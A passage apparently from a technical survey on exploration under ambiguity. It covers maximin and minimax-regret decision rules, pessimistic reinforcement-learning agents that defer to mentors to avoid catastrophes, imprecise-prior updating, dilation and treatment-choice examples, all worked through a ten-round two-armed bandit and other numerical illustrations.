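A policy's guarantee cannot exceed its reward in $\nu_0$, where no policy does better than the safe one. In the ten-round problem, $\nu_0$ is the environment in which B gives a reward of 0.1 every time. More generally, if the set contains an environment in which the untried option never beats the safe one, information about that option has no worst-case value. Even if the agent could learn B's kind before the first round without using a pull, its guaranteed total would still be 5.0, because B might turn out to be bad.

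One pessimistic possibility is therefore enough to stop exploration, however many promising ones the set contains. Ranking policies by their largest regret instead would count the reward lost by always choosing A when B is good, and that can change which policy is chosen.

### When a worst-case agent does explore

The argument fails if every environment contains an option better than the safe one. If the ten-round problem has a third arm, C, and the agent knows that one of B and C is good and the other bad, it can pull B once and switch to C if B is bad. Its worst total is then $0.1 + 9 \times 0.7 = 6.4$, compared with 5.0 from always pulling A, so a maximin agent explores. With three rounds the two policies tie at 1.5, and with four or more, exploring guarantees more.

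A worst-case agent can also learn by accident. If A paid only 0.05, the agent would pull B, because even a bad B pays at least 0.1, and it would then find out which kind B is. The agent might also pull B if earlier data had removed the bad kind from its set, because B would then guarantee at least 7.0.

In all these cases the agent knows something that limits how bad the unfamiliar option can be. Without such knowledge, refusing to explore may be sensible, because the option could be a trap. One remedy is to let someone else explore.

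### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case but sometimes hands control to a mentor. The mentor may be a person or an existing policy that the designers trust.

The agent starts with a countable class of world-models. Each one gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on the entire history and the action the agent takes. Every model has a positive prior weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the resulting set, the agent's own plan is

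$$\pi_t^\beta \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. With $\beta = 0.8$ the agent considers the top two, with $\beta = 0.9$ the top three, and with $\beta = 0.97$ all four. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic by letting less likely models determine the worst case. Cohen and Hutter took the idea from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which uses a maximum where theirs uses a minimum.

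The agent also has a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to their current weights. It then compares the value of following that policy in that world-model with the worst-case value of its own plan. If the mentor policy's value is higher by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

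The requests for help therefore come from a form of Thompson sampling. Worst-case choice alone would not reliably produce them, because an agent that judged asking by its worst case could refuse to ask for the same reason it refuses to try B.

### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, perhaps a catastrophe the designers have not thought of. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

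As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, stays at its initial value. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ remains in the set that the agent plans against. Any plan that would immediately cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a plan with a positive worst-case value or defers to the mentor.

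The remaining risk is that the weight of $\mu$ falls so low that $\mu_E$ drops out of the set along with it. Misleading evidence can do this, but the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. Cohen and Hutter conclude that

$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}] \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the true model's prior weight. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or recognise it, as long as their model class includes $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it does by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The guarantee then covers any event that a program can detect within related limits.

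The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. If $\mu$ has a prior weight of 0.01 and $\mu_E$ has a thousandth of that, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest a period in which the mentor chooses every action, so that the weight of $\mu$ can grow before the agent takes over. This raises $w(\mu)$ but does not change $c_E$, so a complicated event with a small $c_E$ still requires a $\beta$ very close to 1.

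The protection also ends once $E$ has happened, so after the mentor causes it, even harmlessly, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause it again.

### Matching the mentor

With probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. As in Sunehag and Hutter's guarantees, both values are measured from the agent's current position. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes, and point out that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments.

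An example in the same paper shows that the agent can do better than its mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The example also shows a gap in the safety guarantee. Suppose an observer watches the choices, and let $E$ be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the coin is biased towards heads. A mentor flipping the coin alone would probably never cause $E$, but $E$ is certain to happen when the agent is in charge. At high values of $\beta$, the theorem implies that the mentor will usually take the final action that triggers it. The agent can therefore make an event likely even if the mentor takes the last step. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) addresses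 such events with a pessimistic imitator, which tries to copy a demonstrator instead of maximising reward. An upper limit on an event's probability when the demonstrator acts then implies an upper limit when the imitator acts.

All of Cohen and Hutter's guarantees assume that the true environment is in the agent's model class and that the mentor's true policy is among its hypotheses. The first assumption is easy to accept if the class contains all computable environments, but no practical agent can calculate with such a class, and a class small enough to be practical may not contain the true environment. The proof relies on the first assumption because $\mu_E$ is a copy of the true environment. If the true environment is not in the class, the class may have no model that is both accurate so far and pessimistic about $E$.

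### Replacing the worst case with a possible large loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that becomes similarly cautious through ordinary averaging. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. For example, if $L = 99$ and the agent expects 0.9 per step from its usual behaviour, it would reject a new plan that would otherwise give 1 per step unless the chance of a permanent $-99$ was below 0.1 per cent.

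A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random for longer periods, which provides the exploration. There may be several mentors, and the agent eventually matches or beats the best of those it consults often enough. Over the first $n$ steps, the expected number at which it falls noticeably short of that mentor grows more slowly than $n^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that if an event is sufficiently simple, meaning that a short program can detect it from the history, the agent's own plan will not trigger it before a mentor has done so.

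The share of steps on which mentors act goes to zero, but very slowly. At step $t$, if no mentor is in control, one takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and keeps control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, after a million steps, these periods last about 230 steps and the gaps between them about 100, so mentors still act about 70 per cent of the time. After a billion steps, their share is about a quarter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the periods are a tenth as long, and the mentors' share after a million steps is about 19 per cent.

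### How many questions are enough

Both of these agents rely on Bayesian calculations that are impractical for rich model classes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what a mentor can provide without such calculations. In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

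The agent can generalise only by copying what the mentor would do for a similar input. This loses at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs, where $L$ is now a fixed constant. But Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough. If the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds, there are problems in which the mentor always avoids catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes one.

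Their proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many narrow sections. Each section has its own correct action, which gives no information about the others. An agent that is allowed too few questions has to guess in most sections. A wrong action is only slightly dangerous because the sections are narrow, but the small risks accumulate. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and $L = 1$, guessing at random adds an average risk of about 1 in 80,000 per round. The chance of getting through all the rounds is then about 4 in a million.

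The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers it when the candidate disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random times, and also when the current input is far from every earlier input where the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Learning from the answers limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

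Let $q$ be the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds after $n$ rounds are

$$\text{regret} \lesssim n^{-1/(2q+1)}, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim n^{(4q+1)/(4q+2)}.$$

Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. For a million rounds, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions with one dimension, and about 0.52 and 720,000 questions with ten. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than predictions, but they suggest that the guarantee has little practical value when inputs are complicated.

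*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. The agent has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Its regret is the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state and the agent's own total, so it includes everything the agent loses after falling into a trap. This is a stricter test than the one Cohen and Hutter's agent passes. Under similar assumptions about the mentor and about how well its advice generalises, both regret and the number of questions still grow more slowly than $n$. Regret grows as $n^{(2q+1)/(2q+2)}$, which is again close to linear when $q$ is large.

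For an agent without a mentor, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) provides protection through an option to abstain. It assumes that the agent already has a policy that works on familiar inputs. If every input is far from familiar ones, the agent cannot explore safely and its regret must grow linearly. When inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can achieve sublinear regret, though its bound also worsens quickly as the number of dimensions rises. An agent that starts by exploring regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret.

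### What the mentor has to know

A mentor has to be safe, but it does not have to recognise every danger. A careful driver may avoid a bad road without knowing exactly what would happen on it. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with systems in which a human overseer blocks the agent's catastrophic actions, which requires the overseer to spot the danger in time. Their mentor only needs to know a safe action, but it must know one in whatever situation the agent has reached, which may be one the mentor would never have got into.

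Most of the performance guarantees ensure only that the agent matches the mentor, so the agent may never learn about a good option that the mentor never tries. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent approaches optimal reward even with a mediocre mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses.

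In the ten-round problem, a mentor who already knows B's kind removes the conflict. The agent asks once, in the first round, and copies the answer from then on. It earns 5.0 if B is bad and at least 7.0 if B is good, so it never earns less than it would by always pulling A. A mentor who doesn't know B's kind and pulls B to find out has a worst case of 4.6, the same as an agent that explores alone. A mentor who is as cautious as the agent always pulls A, so the agent matches its mentor by earning 5.0 but never learns whether B was better.

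## When ambiguity shrinks with data and when it persists

A worst-case agent avoids an arm as long as its set of possibilities includes one in which the arm is bad enough. Data can therefore lead the agent to try the arm only by removing every such possibility from the set. Whether this happens depends on how the agent updates the set and which features of its environment it assumes stay fixed.

### Updating every prior at once

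Suppose an agent draws balls from an urn, puts each one back, and wants to know the probability of black. Let $\theta$ be the share of black balls. A prior $p$ is a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$, and the likelihood $\ell(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of observing $x$ if $\theta$ is the true share. An agent with ambiguity about $\theta$ has a set of priors, $\mathcal{M}_0$. The simplest way to learn is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keep all the results:

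$$\mathcal{M}_t = \{\,p(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) : p \in \mathcal{M}_0\,\}, \qquad p(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell(x_j \mid \theta).$$

This is prior-by-prior updating. To value a bet on the next draw, the agent uses whichever updated prior is worst for that bet.

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley introduced in 1996, makes the calculation easy. Each of its priors acts like $s$ imaginary draws that the agent adds to the real ones, and the priors differ only in what share of the imaginary draws were black. After $n$ black balls in $N$ real draws, the lowest probability of black comes from assuming that none of the imaginary draws were black, and the highest from assuming that all of them were:

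$$\frac{n}{N+s} \;\le\; P(\text{black}) \;\le\; \frac{n+s}{N+s}.$$

Values of 1 or 2 are usual for $s$. With $s = 2$ and 60 per cent black draws, the range narrows quickly.

| Draws | Black | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.599 | 0.601 |

The width, $s/(N+s)$, measures how much the choice of prior still matters, not how far the sample average may be from the true mean. A 95 per cent confidence interval of the kind used for bandits extends about 0.43 either side of the average after 10 draws and 0.04 after 1,000. The top of the Dirichlet range is therefore too low to serve as UCB's optimistic index.

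### Priors that data cannot move

Before any draws, the Dirichlet range for the next ball is 0 to 1, as it would be under complete ignorance. The agent can still learn because $s$ limits how much weight any prior has against the data. A completely vacuous set has no such limit, since it contains every distribution over $\theta$. One of its priors puts all its probability on 1 per cent of the balls being black, and another puts all of it on 99 per cent. Bayes' rule leaves both priors unchanged even after 600 black balls in 1,000 draws, and the range stays at 0 to 1 however many more balls the agent draws.

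Removing the priors that are outright certain does not make the ambiguity shrink, because for any amount of data, the set still contains priors so concentrated that the data hardly change them. The same happens in the Dirichlet model if $s$ can be arbitrarily large.

Another solution is to discard priors that explain the data badly. Under maximum-likelihood updating, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1993, the agent applies Bayes' rule only to the priors that gave the data the highest probability:

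$$\mathcal{M}_t^{\text{ML}} = \Big\{\,p(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) : p \in \arg\max_{p' \in \mathcal{M}_0} \int \prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell(x_j \mid \theta)\,dp'(\theta)\Big\}.$$

This can eliminate too many priors. Suppose the set has one prior for each possible share of black balls, and each prior assigns probability 1 to its share. After a single black draw, only the prior under which every ball is black remains.

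*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) proposes a rule between these extremes. The agent keeps a prior if the probability of the data under that prior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest probability under any prior. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same set of certainties, the agent keeps the shares between about 0.27 and 0.87 after six black balls in ten draws, and those between about 0.57 and 0.63 after 600 in 1,000. These ranges behave like confidence intervals. The agent repeats the test on the full record after every draw, so a prior it has dropped can come back.

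### Fixed urns and changing urns

In all these examples $\theta$ settles the probability of black exactly. Massimo Marinacci proved in *Learning from Ambiguous Urns* (2002) that ambiguity then disappears in the long run for someone who samples with replacement from an Ellsberg urn. The reason is easiest to see when there are finitely many possible mixes and every prior gives the true one, $\theta^*$, a probability of at least $\kappa > 0$. For every prior in the set,

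$$\frac{p(\theta \ne \theta^* \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)}{p(\theta^* \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)} \;\le\; \frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\;\max_{\theta \ne \theta^*}\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\ell(x_j \mid \theta)}{\ell(x_j \mid \theta^*)}.$$

The product goes to zero as draws accumulate, so all the priors eventually lead to the same conclusion about the mix. They then also give the same prediction for the next draw, because each mix has a single likelihood.

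Epstein and Schneider drop the assumption of a single likelihood. Their urn holds five balls. One is a "coin ball", whose colour a fair coin toss decides at the start. The other four include at least one black and one white, and the agent knows nothing else about them. In one version the urn never changes. In the other, a new administrator replaces the four balls before every draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did, while the coin ball keeps its colour. The two versions look the same before the first draw, but after many draws with 60 per cent black, only the agent with the unchanging urn can conclude that the next ball has a 0.6 chance of being black. For the changing urn,

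$$P(\text{black} \mid \text{coin ball black}) \in [0.4,\,0.8], \qquad P(\text{black} \mid \text{coin ball white}) \in [0.2,\,0.6].$$

Learning the coin ball's colour moves the range, but nothing in the record narrows it further.

A theory in their full model is therefore a prior together with a sequence of likelihoods, one for each past draw, all from an admissible set $\mathcal{L}$. The agent keeps the theory if

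$$\int \prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell_j(x_j \mid \theta)\,dp(\theta) \;\ge\; \alpha \max_{p',\,\ell'_1,\dots,\ell'_t}\int \prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell'_j(x_j \mid \theta)\,dp'(\theta),$$

and then updates its prior by Bayes' rule using those likelihoods. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives maximum-likelihood updating, and setting it to zero keeps every theory, as prior-by-prior updating does. To predict the next draw, the agent combines each surviving posterior with every likelihood in $\mathcal{L}$. The test can reject an account of past urns, but it never removes anything from $\mathcal{L}$.

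Epstein and Schneider prove that if the observed frequencies settle down and one value $\theta^*$ fits them best, all the posteriors converge on it, provided the priors don't give it vanishingly small weight. The lower expectation of a payoff $f$ from the next draw then tends to

$$\min_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \ell(\cdot \mid \theta^*)}[f(x)].$$

If the agent judges the coin ball to be black, it values a bet that pays 1 on black at 0.4 from then on. Arm B in the ten-round problem has the same structure. Its kind corresponds to $\theta$, and nature's freedom within the range to $\mathcal{L}$.

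Their model of stock returns separates the two kinds of uncertainty in one formula. The mean monthly return is a fixed part, which the investor can learn, plus a changing part of size at most $\bar\lambda$, which the investor cannot. After $t$ months with average return $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean lies within

$$\bar r \pm \left(\bar\lambda + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{-2\ln\alpha}{t}}\right).$$

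With their figure of 19 per cent for annual volatility and $\alpha = 0.1$, the second term falls from about 3.4 percentage points after one year to about 0.4 points after the 79 years of data they use, while the $\bar\lambda$ term stays the same.

An agent can converge on the wrong answer. In the changing urn, the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black whenever more than half of the draws are black. But the coin ball could be white and every administrator could have put in three black balls, which would also produce 60 per cent black draws. The agent would then settle on the range 0.4 to 0.8 when the correct one is 0.2 to 0.6. It makes this error because the test allows a theory to assume a different mix for each past urn to match the ball drawn from it, with three black balls for every black draw and one for every white draw. Under those assumptions, a black coin ball fits the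 draws better. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent would continue to treat both colours as possible.

### Observations that widen the range

More data can also increase ambiguity for a while. The agent with the changing urn starts with a probability of exactly 0.5 that the coin ball is black. After five draws, three of them black, Epstein and Schneider's rule with $\alpha = 0.1$ widens this to a range of 0.4 to 0.8, because the agent doesn't know how much of the result to attribute to the other four balls. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the range is wider after 20 draws than after five, and narrows only later.

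Dilation is a more extreme case, in which the range widens whatever the agent observes. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman gave it this name in 1993. Take a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads with unknown probability $q$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both and reports only whether they match. If they do, the probability that the fair coin shows heads is

$$\frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)} = q.$$

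If they don't match, the probability is $1-q$. Either report turns a probability of exactly 0.5 into a range from 0 to 1. Discarding implausible priors doesn't narrow this range, because a match has probability 0.5 for every value of $q$.

The agent now chooses between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin shows heads. Without the report, the bet is worth 0.5 and the agent takes it. After either report, the bet's worst case is 0 and the agent takes the 0.4. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the report, although hearing it would do no harm if the agent could commit to the bet beforehand. Li's *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity* shows more generally that extra information is not always more valuable to someone facing ambiguity.

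Epstein and Schneider avoid the conflict between plans and later choices by building the agent's overall set of distributions from its one-step-ahead sets. In the coin example, however, this makes the agent treat the fair coin as ambiguous from the start, so the bet is worth nothing to it even before the report. Infra-Bayesian agents use a different update, which also tracks what a plan would have earned if the observation had been different.

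### Willingness to try an ambiguous arm

With a single prior, independent arms and discounted rewards, the best bandit policy pulls the arm with the highest Gittins index. The index is the highest discounted reward per discounted round that an arm offers when the agent may stop pulling it at any time:

$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t X_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

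Here $\tau$ is the number of pulls before the agent stops, which can depend on the results, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An uncertain arm's index can be higher than its average reward, because the agent can keep pulling the arm if it turns out well and leave if it doesn't.

Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, extends the index to sets of priors and proves that choosing the arm with the highest index is still optimal. An agent has less incentive to try an arm as that arm becomes more ambiguous, and more incentive as the other arms do. But greater risk in an unknown arm typically makes it more attractive. Li also finds that the new index can be lower than the ordinary index for every prior in the set, so there may be no single pessimistic prior that reproduces the agent's choices. The worst prior can differ from one plan to another and from one run of results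 to another.

The ten-round problem shows similar effects if the agent has a range of probabilities that B is good. Nature still picks the worst probability in that range, and A still yields 0.5 per round, or 5.0 in total.

| Probability that B is good | Guaranteed total from trying B once | Most the agent would pay to be told B's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 5.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.08 | 0.32 |
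| 0.1 to 0.9 | 4.84 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 1 | 4.60 | 0 |

All four ranges have the same midpoint, but the agent tries B only in the first two cases. Making A ambiguous can reverse the agent's choice. If A's reward could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 in each round, always pulling A would guarantee only 3.0, while trying B once would guarantee 3.22 when the probability that B is good ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

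The last column rises and then falls as pessimism increases. If the agent is going to try B anyway, information is valuable because it could prevent a wasted pull, which a more pessimistic agent thinks is more likely. Once the agent is too pessimistic to try B without the information, the information is useful only if B turns out to be good, and further pessimism lowers its value. Auster, Che and Mierendorff, in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, find a related pattern in an agent that gathers information before an irreversible decision and updates prior by prior. Compared with a Bayesian, it tends to gather too much information when its uncertainty is modest and may stop too soon when its uncertainty is high.

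Anderson (2012) tested whether people are both reluctant to experiment and eager to be told in this way. Subjects faced six two-armed bandits, and for each bandit the experiment measured the subject's Gittins index and how much the subject would pay to learn an arm's true mean. The indices were significantly lower than optimal and the payments significantly higher, as ambiguity aversion predicts. A general tendency to undervalue information would explain the low indices but not the high payments.

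The experiment is weaker evidence about ambiguity in the strict sense, which means having no probability at all. The demonstration versions on the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* page draw each arm's mean from a beta distribution, and each pull pays off or doesn't. The dissertation that first reported the work, Anderson's *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2001), describes ambiguity aversion as a distaste for variance in the distribution that the means come from, which is a dislike of a known spread. It also reports that subjects' errors changed with the horizon but not with small changes in the mean and variance, which should affect errors under the ambiguity explanation. It suggests that mental shortcuts also contribute.

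*A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) reports that people explore too little when they choose between one unknown arm and a known one, but too much when several arms are unknown. In the usual one-armed design, the experimenter tells subjects the prior probabilities, so people can explore too little even when the prior is unambiguous. Hudja and Woods suggest that mistaken beliefs about exploration may be the cause. So although ambiguity aversion can reduce exploration, a person who avoids an unfamiliar arm need not be ambiguity-averse.

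### A failure to learn or a limit on learning

If an agent's range is still wide after thousands of draws, the agent may have failed to use the data, or the data may not have contained the answer. Experiments have not settled which explanation applies to people. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* starts from experiments by Nicholls and colleagues (2015), in which people's violations of the sure-thing principle did not decrease with learning. Under this principle, a choice between two options should not depend on cases in which both pay the same. The paper's model allows ambiguity to persist even with a single fixed urn, whereas it vanishes in Marinacci's and Epstein and Schneider's models. Persistence in that setting reflects the learner's stubbornness, since the draws provide enough information to learn the urn's mix.

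Epstein and Schneider argue that when urns change from draw to draw, it is the ordinary Bayesian who is mistaken. A Bayesian who models the draws as coming from one unknown mix is certain in advance that the frequencies will converge, and stays certain even if that assumption is false. No finite sample can distinguish a constant process from many that change from draw to draw, so an agent that narrows its range to a point relies on an assumption the sample cannot confirm.

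The same argument applies to an agent that never narrows its range. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model takes the division between learnable and unlearnable features as given. If the agent classifies a regular feature as unlearnable, it will ignore the regularity however long it lasts.

Adding "the urn never changes" to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve this under their test. Suppose the urn is fixed, with three black balls out of five, and the first ten draws include six black. The fixed-urn hypothesis gives that sequence a probability of about 0.0012. The changing-urn theory with a black coin ball gives it about 0.034 once each past urn is fitted to its draw. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent would reject the true hypothesis after ten draws because the vaguer changing-urn theory can always fit the draws more closely. A test that penalized theories for this flexibility might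 avoid the error, but the agent would then need a way to weigh the possible sequences of urns against one another, which the model assumes it lacks.

Suppose arm A pays 0.75 and arm B averaged 0.8 over 1,000 earlier pulls. An agent that treats B's average as unlearnable can still count on only 0.7 from B, so it stays with A. If B goes on averaging 0.8, the agent gives up 50 in reward over the next 1,000 rounds. If B's average falls to 0.7 instead, an agent that trusted the record and stayed with B would lose the same amount.

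## Judging an explorer by regret or by guaranteed value

The maximin rule counts what an agent may lose by trusting B's record but not what it may lose by staying with A, because an agent that stays with A still earns everything A guaranteed. Regret includes both losses. For a set of environments $\mathcal{M}$, the two criteria are

$$\text{maximin:}\quad \max_{\pi}\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}, \qquad\qquad \text{minimax regret:}\quad \min_{\pi}\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\nu}-V^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big].$$

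Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, recommended the worst-case criterion (maximin) in 1950 for experimenters who have no prior distribution. Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" in the 1951 paper that introduced minimax regret. Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that maximin ranks actions by their worst outcome, while minimax regret ranks them by their largest shortfall from the best outcome achievable in the same environment. The two criteria agree if the best achievable reward is the same in every environment.

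### The ten-round problem scored by regret

In the ten-round problem, regret is measured against pulling the better arm in every round. Each policy's regret is largest when B's expected reward stays at 0.9 or at 0.1.

| Policy | Regret if B pays 0.9 | Regret if B pays 0.1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Always B | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Try B once | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

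An agent that always pulls A earns 5.0 when it could have earned 9.0. Trying B once risks a regret of only 0.4, from one bad pull, so a minimax-regret agent explores where a maximin agent does not. A longer horizon strengthens the case for exploring, because the largest regret from always pulling A grows with every round, while the largest regret from trying B once stays the same. UCB's worst-case bound similarly limits regret when arms take many pulls to learn about.

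Randomising lowers the largest regret a little more. If the agent tries B with probability 10/11 and otherwise always pulls A, its expected regret is at most 0.36. No policy can do better, because every policy has expected regret of at least 0.36 if B pays 0.9 with probability 1/11 and 0.1 otherwise. Statisticians call such a prior least favourable, since it makes the lowest achievable regret as high as possible. A maximin agent instead acts as if B had no chance of being good.

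An agent that minimises its maximum regret can still risk a trap. Suppose that a bad B pays 0.1 on the first pull and then all rewards stop, whichever arm the agent pulls. Trying B in the first round now risks a regret of 4.9, which is more than the 4.0 from always pulling A. But if the agent pulls A five times and then tries B, its regret is at most 2.0 if B is good and 2.4 if B is bad. Minimax regret therefore still ranks this plan above always pulling A, even though it could end all rewards halfway through.

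### A known treatment and a new one

A medical trial raises the same conflict, with trial data in place of the first pull. Suppose an existing treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one has an unknown success rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Ten patients try the new treatment and $X$ of them recover. A rule $\delta$ gives the probability of using the new treatment on later patients after each possible result. The expected share of later patients who recover is

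$$W(\delta,\theta) = 0.5 + (\theta - 0.5)\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[\delta(X)].$$

A rule that never uses the new treatment guarantees 0.5. Any other rule uses it after at least one possible result. If $\theta$ is above 0 but below 0.5, every result from no recoveries to ten can occur, so $W$ falls below 0.5. The only maximin rule is therefore to keep the old treatment, even if all ten patients recover, and the same would be true of a trial with 10,000 patients. If the old treatment's success rate could also be anything from 0 to 1, every rule would guarantee 0, so all rules would tie under maximin.

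Savage complained that a maximin choice might stay the same no matter how much relevant experimentation was done, and Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, used minimax regret instead of maximin. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that maximin also keeps the status quo, whatever the data, in problems where even unlimited data might not show which treatment is better.

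With ten patients, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the new treatment if more than five recover, keep the old one if fewer than five do, and toss a coin if exactly five do. Its regret is largest, about 0.027 per later patient, when $\theta$ is near 0.38 or 0.62. The largest regret from always keeping the old treatment is 0.5. *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) finds that the minimax-regret rule is often close to choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial, though the two can differ considerably in small samples and under some trial designs.

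Manski also describes his analysis, with Daniel Nagin, of young male offenders in Utah. Judges had confined 11 per cent of them, and 23 per cent of this group did not reoffend within two years. Of the 89 per cent not confined, 41 per cent did not reoffend. If nothing is known about how either group would have responded to the other sentence, the two possible mandates compare as follows.

| Mandate | Guaranteed share who do not reoffend | Largest regret |
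|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Confine no one | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Under maximin, the state would confine no one, which is close to what judges already did. Under minimax regret, it would confine every offender, because confinement might have prevented every new offence among the large group that judges did not confine, though the data contain no evidence that it would have. If the state can divide offenders between the two sentences, minimax regret leads it to confine 55 per cent of them, and the largest regret falls to 0.25.

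Dividing people in this way also produces data on both options, although the calculation does not count this benefit. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski warns that favouring existing policy can prevent a society from learning the merits of innovations, and he studies divided treatment as a way to learn them.

### When the set of options changes

Regret depends on which options are available, so removing an option that the agent would not have chosen can change its choice between the others. Herman Chernoff thought this a very serious defect when he described it in 1954. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show how it can lead to procrastination, using a student who has an exam in two days. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the student's payoffs are these:

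| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 13 | 7 | No longer possible |
| Play, then study | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Play both days | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

On the first day, the student plans to play that day and study the next. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible, so the best achievable result for a hard exam drops from 13 to 9. Playing again now has the smaller maximum regret, so the student abandons the plan despite learning nothing new. A maximin student would plan from the start to play on both days and would keep to that plan, because each plan's worst payoff doesn't depend on which other plans are available.

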